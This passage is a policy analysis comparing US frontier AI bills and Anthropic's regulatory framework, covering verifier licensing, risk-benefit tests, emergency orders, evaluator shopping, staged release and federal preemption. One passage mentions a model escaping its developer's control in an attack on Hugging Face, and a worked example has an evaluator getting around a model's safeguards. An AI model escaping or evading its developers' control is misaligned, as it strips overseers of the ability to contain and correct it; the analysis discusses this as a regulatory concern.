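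| | Hawley-Blumenthal bill | FRONTIER Act (July text) | Senate draft (September) | Anthropic's framework and leaked draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations, with more duties for bigger companies | Most advanced capabilities | Framework: over 10^25 operations, plus over $500 million a year in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research |
| What the developer must show | That it took part | That benefits outweigh catastrophic risk | That it designed the product to prevent catastrophe | Framework: how large the remaining risks are |
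| Who tests and who pays | Department of Energy | Licensed verifier that the developer hires | In dispute | Framework: independent evaluator, perhaps from pooled funds. Leaked draft: evaluator needs no licence |
| Government's power | Bar release | Suspend or restrict development, release or internal use | Block release | Framework: fines, bans on further models, limits on existing ones. Leaked draft: ask a court to block |
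| Threshold for using it | Refusal to take part | Imminent catastrophic risk | Model judged unsafe | Framework: significant catastrophic risk, or a missing or poor evaluation. Leaked draft: imminent catastrophic risk |
| Updates and internal use | Bar applies to release | New report after a substantial change; internal use covered | No text published | Framework: new report if capability rises or safeguards weaken; riskier internal models covered |
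| Appeal | No special procedure | Hearing, then federal court | Federal court | Framework: fast court review. Leaked draft: court decides first |

### A risk-benefit test applied by private verifiers

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have private verifiers apply the FDA's test by judging for themselves whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks. Under the bill, a developer's safeguards are acceptable if they ensure that the model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how large and how likely each is.

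Larger developers would face more checking. Any company that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish a report by the day of release and report serious incidents within 72 hours. A company that had earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would also have to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check that it followed the framework, which is ordinary conformity assessment.

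Under the bill, only companies with both more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need a licensed verifier. A company that had spent $15 billion on a powerful model but had little revenue would therefore avoid the strictest check. The government could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them, even if dangerous models became cheaper to train.

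The verifier would report to the government and the developer at least once every six months. The developer would have 14 days to say how it would address any problems, and the verifier would have another seven to say whether that response was enough. The developer would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of getting it.

The benefit test has three gaps. The bill doesn't say what evidence of benefit a developer needs, whereas the FDA wanted a randomised trial of the SAPIEN valve. The test counts only the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys more than $1 billion in property, so a model that helped with thousands of smaller frauds could pass. It also compares a model's benefits with its risks, but not with the benefits of a safer release. If general release would bring $10 billion in benefits and an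 expected loss of $9 billion, the model passes, even if giving it only to selected defenders would do more good overall.

One strength of the bill is that verifiers would examine risks from a developer's internal use of its models as well as from their sale. Another is that a model escaping its developer's control would probably count as a reportable incident, so OpenAI would have had 72 hours to report the attack on Hugging Face after realising what had happened. After that attack, Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add specific rules on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

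Unlike the emergency power, the verification system would take time to set up. The government would have 180 days to write licensing rules, and the largest developers would need a verifier one year after the first verifier with spare capacity got its licence. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027 and that first licence came six months after the rules, the requirement would start in about January 2029.

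### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend a model for up to 45 days on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but the secretary could skip both if there was no time. The developer would then have ten days to ask for a hearing, and the secretary would have to defend the order and decide the case within 30 days of the request. A final order would last 90 days, and each renewal would need new findings. The secretary would have to publish final orders, with redactions where necessary.

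Anthropic would have been better off under these rules when the government shut down Fable 5, because it would have had a written explanation, the conditions for lifting the order and a hearing. But except on constitutional grounds, a developer could not challenge a provisional order in court until a final order replaced it. Fable was offline for less than three weeks, so the whole shutdown could have happened under the bill without a judge reviewing the evidence.

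The bill would also make this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. They could no longer use export controls for that purpose, though they might still be able to cite a different reason, such as Chinese access to the technology. The commerce secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, would make the decision. The secretary would also appoint the under secretary who licenses verifiers, and could overrule that official on emergency orders. The bill's procedure is much better than that of the 2026 reviews, but the regulator would not be insulated from the White House.

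### One model under two proposals

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a very large developer releases a model that is unusually good at hacking. Over the next year the model will bring users $20 billion in benefits, but it might help someone carry out an attack that does $100 billion in damage. The developer puts the chance of such an attack at 0.1%. Its outside evaluator, which has found a way around the safeguards, puts it at 5%.

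Under the FRONTIER Act, the verifier would compare the benefits with the expected loss:

5% × $100 billion = $5 billion

This is a quarter of the benefits, so the model passes even on the evaluator's figures. The dispute over the safeguards does not change the result, because the model would fail only if the chance of an attack were above 20%.

Anthropic's June framework leads to a different result, because it doesn't count benefits. The government could act if either the developer's or the evaluator's assessment found a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". The framework doesn't define "significant", but the evaluator's estimate of a one-in-20 chance of a $100 billion attack would surely qualify, and that would be enough even though the developer's estimate of one in 1,000 might not. Under one of the framework's options, the government would have to sue, and could seek a fine, or a ban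 on the developer's next models until the developer fixed its safeguards. Anthropic proposes limiting models already on sale only in extreme cases.

Now suppose the benefits are only $2 billion, because rival models can do most of the same work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model fails on the evaluator's figures, which still give an expected loss of $5 billion, but passes on the developer's, which give $0.1 billion. The verifier would recommend better safeguards, and the developer could reply that the verifier was wrong. The bill itself sets no penalty for rejecting a recommendation, so the model could stay on sale with a published report that its risks outweighed its benefits.

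The commerce secretary might still step in, depending on what "imminent" means. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "a present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of large-scale harm. Taken literally, this definition makes a 5% chance that exists today a present risk, so the secretary could suspend the model even in the first case, where it had passed its assessment. In ordinary English, an imminent risk means that an attack is close, so the secretary could not act in either case. Courts would have to choose between the two readings.

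Under Anthropic's leaked draft, the government would have to convince a court that the danger was imminent. The model would stay on sale in both cases unless the court took the literal reading. In this example, the leaked draft is weaker than Anthropic's June framework.

### Amodei's essays and their critics

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued for stronger regulation in several essays in 2026. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June, compared frontier models with cars, aircraft and drugs, and proposed a system like that of the US Federal Aviation Administration. Third parties would have to test each model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed to meet high safety standards.

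Anthropic's framework, released with the essay, is less strict than the comparison with aircraft suggests. An airliner needs a certificate before it carries passengers. Under the framework, a developer would publish its own test results when it released a model, but outside evaluators would review the overall risk report that the developer would publish every six months. A model could therefore be on sale for months before an outside review of it appeared.

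*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued in September that companies should slow down so that safety work could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned this into an outline for legislation, calling for risk assessments, testing and audits, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Amodei also wanted *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees, and proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days. By comparison, the longest review under Trump's executive order is 30 days, and the public waited 63 days between the announcement of Mythos Preview and the release of Fable 5.

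Embedded evaluators are the best of these ideas for catching dishonesty. PIP's employees could hide the unapproved gel because they knew when the auditors were coming. An evaluator who was there every day would be harder to fool, but also more likely to become friendly with the staff. Anthropic says it has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these rules. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei called for a slowdown, the company was leading the race and preparing to go public. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but questions whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. Others, including David Sacks in October 2025, when he was Trump's AI adviser, have accused Anthropic of *regulatory capture*, which means bending regulation to suit the companies it covers.

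Anthropic's framework would apply only to companies with at least $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending, for which an evaluator's fee would be a minor cost. This doesn't fit well with the simplest version of the accusation, that Anthropic wants to burden small rivals with paperwork. The rules on pace are more open to suspicion, because a company that is ahead when everyone slows down is likely to stay ahead. A slowdown may still be a good idea, but this is a good reason for someone other than the leading companies to set the pace.

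Other critics think Anthropic asks for too little. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) calls the company's idea of best practice "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. Safety advocates said the leaked draft was weaker than the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. They seem to be right, although both proposals set the same threshold of imminent catastrophic risk. Under the leaked draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and the government would have to convince a court before it could block a model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary block one without going to court first. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would revise the draft, but the change it described concerned state law.

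### Who should choose the evaluator

The FRONTIER Act would let a developer choose its verifier, as European device makers do. To get a licence, a verifier would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry, even though its income would come from AI companies. Because there are only a few very large developers, a verifier might have two clients, and losing one would cost it half its revenue.

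The choice matters even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose five evaluators each have a 20% chance of wrongly passing a dangerous model, and their mistakes are independent. If the government assigns one at random, the chance of a wrong pass is 20%. If the developer can find out in advance which of them would pass the model, it needs only one, and the chance is

1 − 0.8^5 = 67%

Real evaluators would share some methods and mistakes, so the gap would be smaller. Anthropic's framework recognises the danger of "evaluator shopping". It suggests that the government rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, particularly in high-stakes cases. It also suggests that developers could pay into a common fund.

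The main objection to random assignment is practical. Few organisations can test whether a frontier model could help someone make biological weapons, and some that can may be poor at testing whether it could help with cyberattacks. Each new evaluator also needs access to secrets that criminals and foreign governments want to steal. The government could reduce both problems by assigning evaluators from a small specialist pool for each risk and keeping each evaluator in place for two or three years.

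The FRONTIER Act also tries to discourage leniency by threatening a verifier with the loss of its licence if a model it approved turns out to be unacceptably dangerous, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix. But the bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except for deaths or serious injuries caused by wilful misconduct. French courts held TÜV Rheinland liable for negligence over PIP's implants, and a similar claim would fail under this bill. Without some protection, though, perhaps few companies would accept the work, because a single catastrophe could cost a verifier far more than it was worth.

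A government agency could do the testing itself, as Hawley and Blumenthal propose. Klobuchar also wants developers to work with government experts, and Stan reports that the Senate negotiators disagree about who should run the tests. A public tester would not depend on developers for business, but the White House's growing power over the government's AI testers shows that it might be under political control.

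### Who should write the tests

Under the FRONTIER Act, each verifier would propose its own tests and methods, and the government would decide whether they were good enough for a licence. Amodei calls a similar idea "regulatory markets", in which the government would set the goal and private organisations would compete to find the best way of checking that it is met. SB 813, a 2025 California bill that did not pass, would have had the state authorise private bodies to certify models and would have given certified developers some legal protection.

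Private bodies can usually change their tests faster than a government can change a regulation, which matters when a new model solves every problem in an old test. The FRONTIER Act would require verifiers to explain how they would keep their tests up to date, and the government could revoke a verifier's licence if its methods became obsolete. But two verifiers might test for the same risk in different ways, which would make their results hard to compare, and a developer might prefer the verifier with the easier test.

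Minimum tests set by the government would help. The FRONTIER Act already tells the government to write minimum requirements for assessments, but good requirements are hard to write. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises an OpenAI proposal for describing the override of state laws in much more detail than how to measure risk or who would assess it. The FRONTIER Act says much more about assessors but still leaves the measurement of risk to them.

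### Releasing a model in stages

A law could treat each expansion of access to a model as a separate decision. The developer might first give the model to vetted defenders, then sell it to customers whose identity it had checked, and then offer it to everyone. Publishing the model's parameters would come last, because publication can't be undone.

Neither the FRONTIER Act nor Anthropic's framework requires such stages, but the FRONTIER Act includes some elements of them. An emergency order could allow a model only for particular people or uses, or only with particular safeguards, instead of banning it. A developer that published a model's parameters would have to treat this as a substantial modification and issue a new report, even if the model had not changed. However, the bill would not have the government agree to the steps in advance, whereas the FDA does so for AI devices by approving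 change control plans. An emergency order also requires an imminent risk, so the secretary could limit access only after the danger had become acute.

Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview shows why approving a model in stages could be worthwhile: defenders got much of the benefit before the public had a similar model. A government could also use what it learned at one stage to decide on the next. If the first customers made 300,000 requests without the model misbehaving, the rule of three would put the rate of misbehaviour below one in 100,000 for similar use. But vetted defenders rarely attack the safeguards as criminals would, so the government would learn more from the first stage about how useful the model is and how it behaves than about how people might misuse it.

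Staged release also gives an advantage to whoever gets access first. Some of the world's largest companies were among the first users of Mythos Preview, while most smaller ones had to wait. A law could reduce this unfairness by setting public criteria for early access and a deadline for the developer or the government to justify any further delay.

### Whether federal law should override state law

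Trahan supported the FRONTIER Act in July partly because it would give developers "a single, clear national standard" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*). If three states require three different reports on the same model, the developer does more paperwork without making the model any safer. But states have acted faster than Congress, and a weak federal law could stop them from going further.

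The sponsors narrowed the override between June and July but removed its expiry date. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that their June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden state laws for three years. One safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill would block new state obligations on developers in three areas: disclosure, outside audits and incident reports concerning catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, regulate how businesses use AI and apply general laws. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, a non-profit that promotes audits of AI developers, praised the narrower override and the strong auditing provisions.

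Anthropic's position has been less clear. In its June framework, the company says Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as the framework, and only on the subjects that law covers. The leaked draft would have overridden some state laws, in wording that Anthropic later called "not precise enough". In a November essay, Amodei wrote that federal law should mainly set a minimum standard, with states free to go further in most areas, and that following it should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who criticises much else in the essay, strongly agrees with both points.

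The FRONTIER Act also has a timing problem. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the override is aimed at laws such as SB 53. The override would apply as soon as the bill became law, but developers would have up to a year to publish the frameworks the federal law requires. California could therefore lose the power to enforce its framework rule up to a year before the federal one began, unless courts decided that SB 53's existing duties were not "new". Congress could close this gap by starting the override on the same day as the federal duties.
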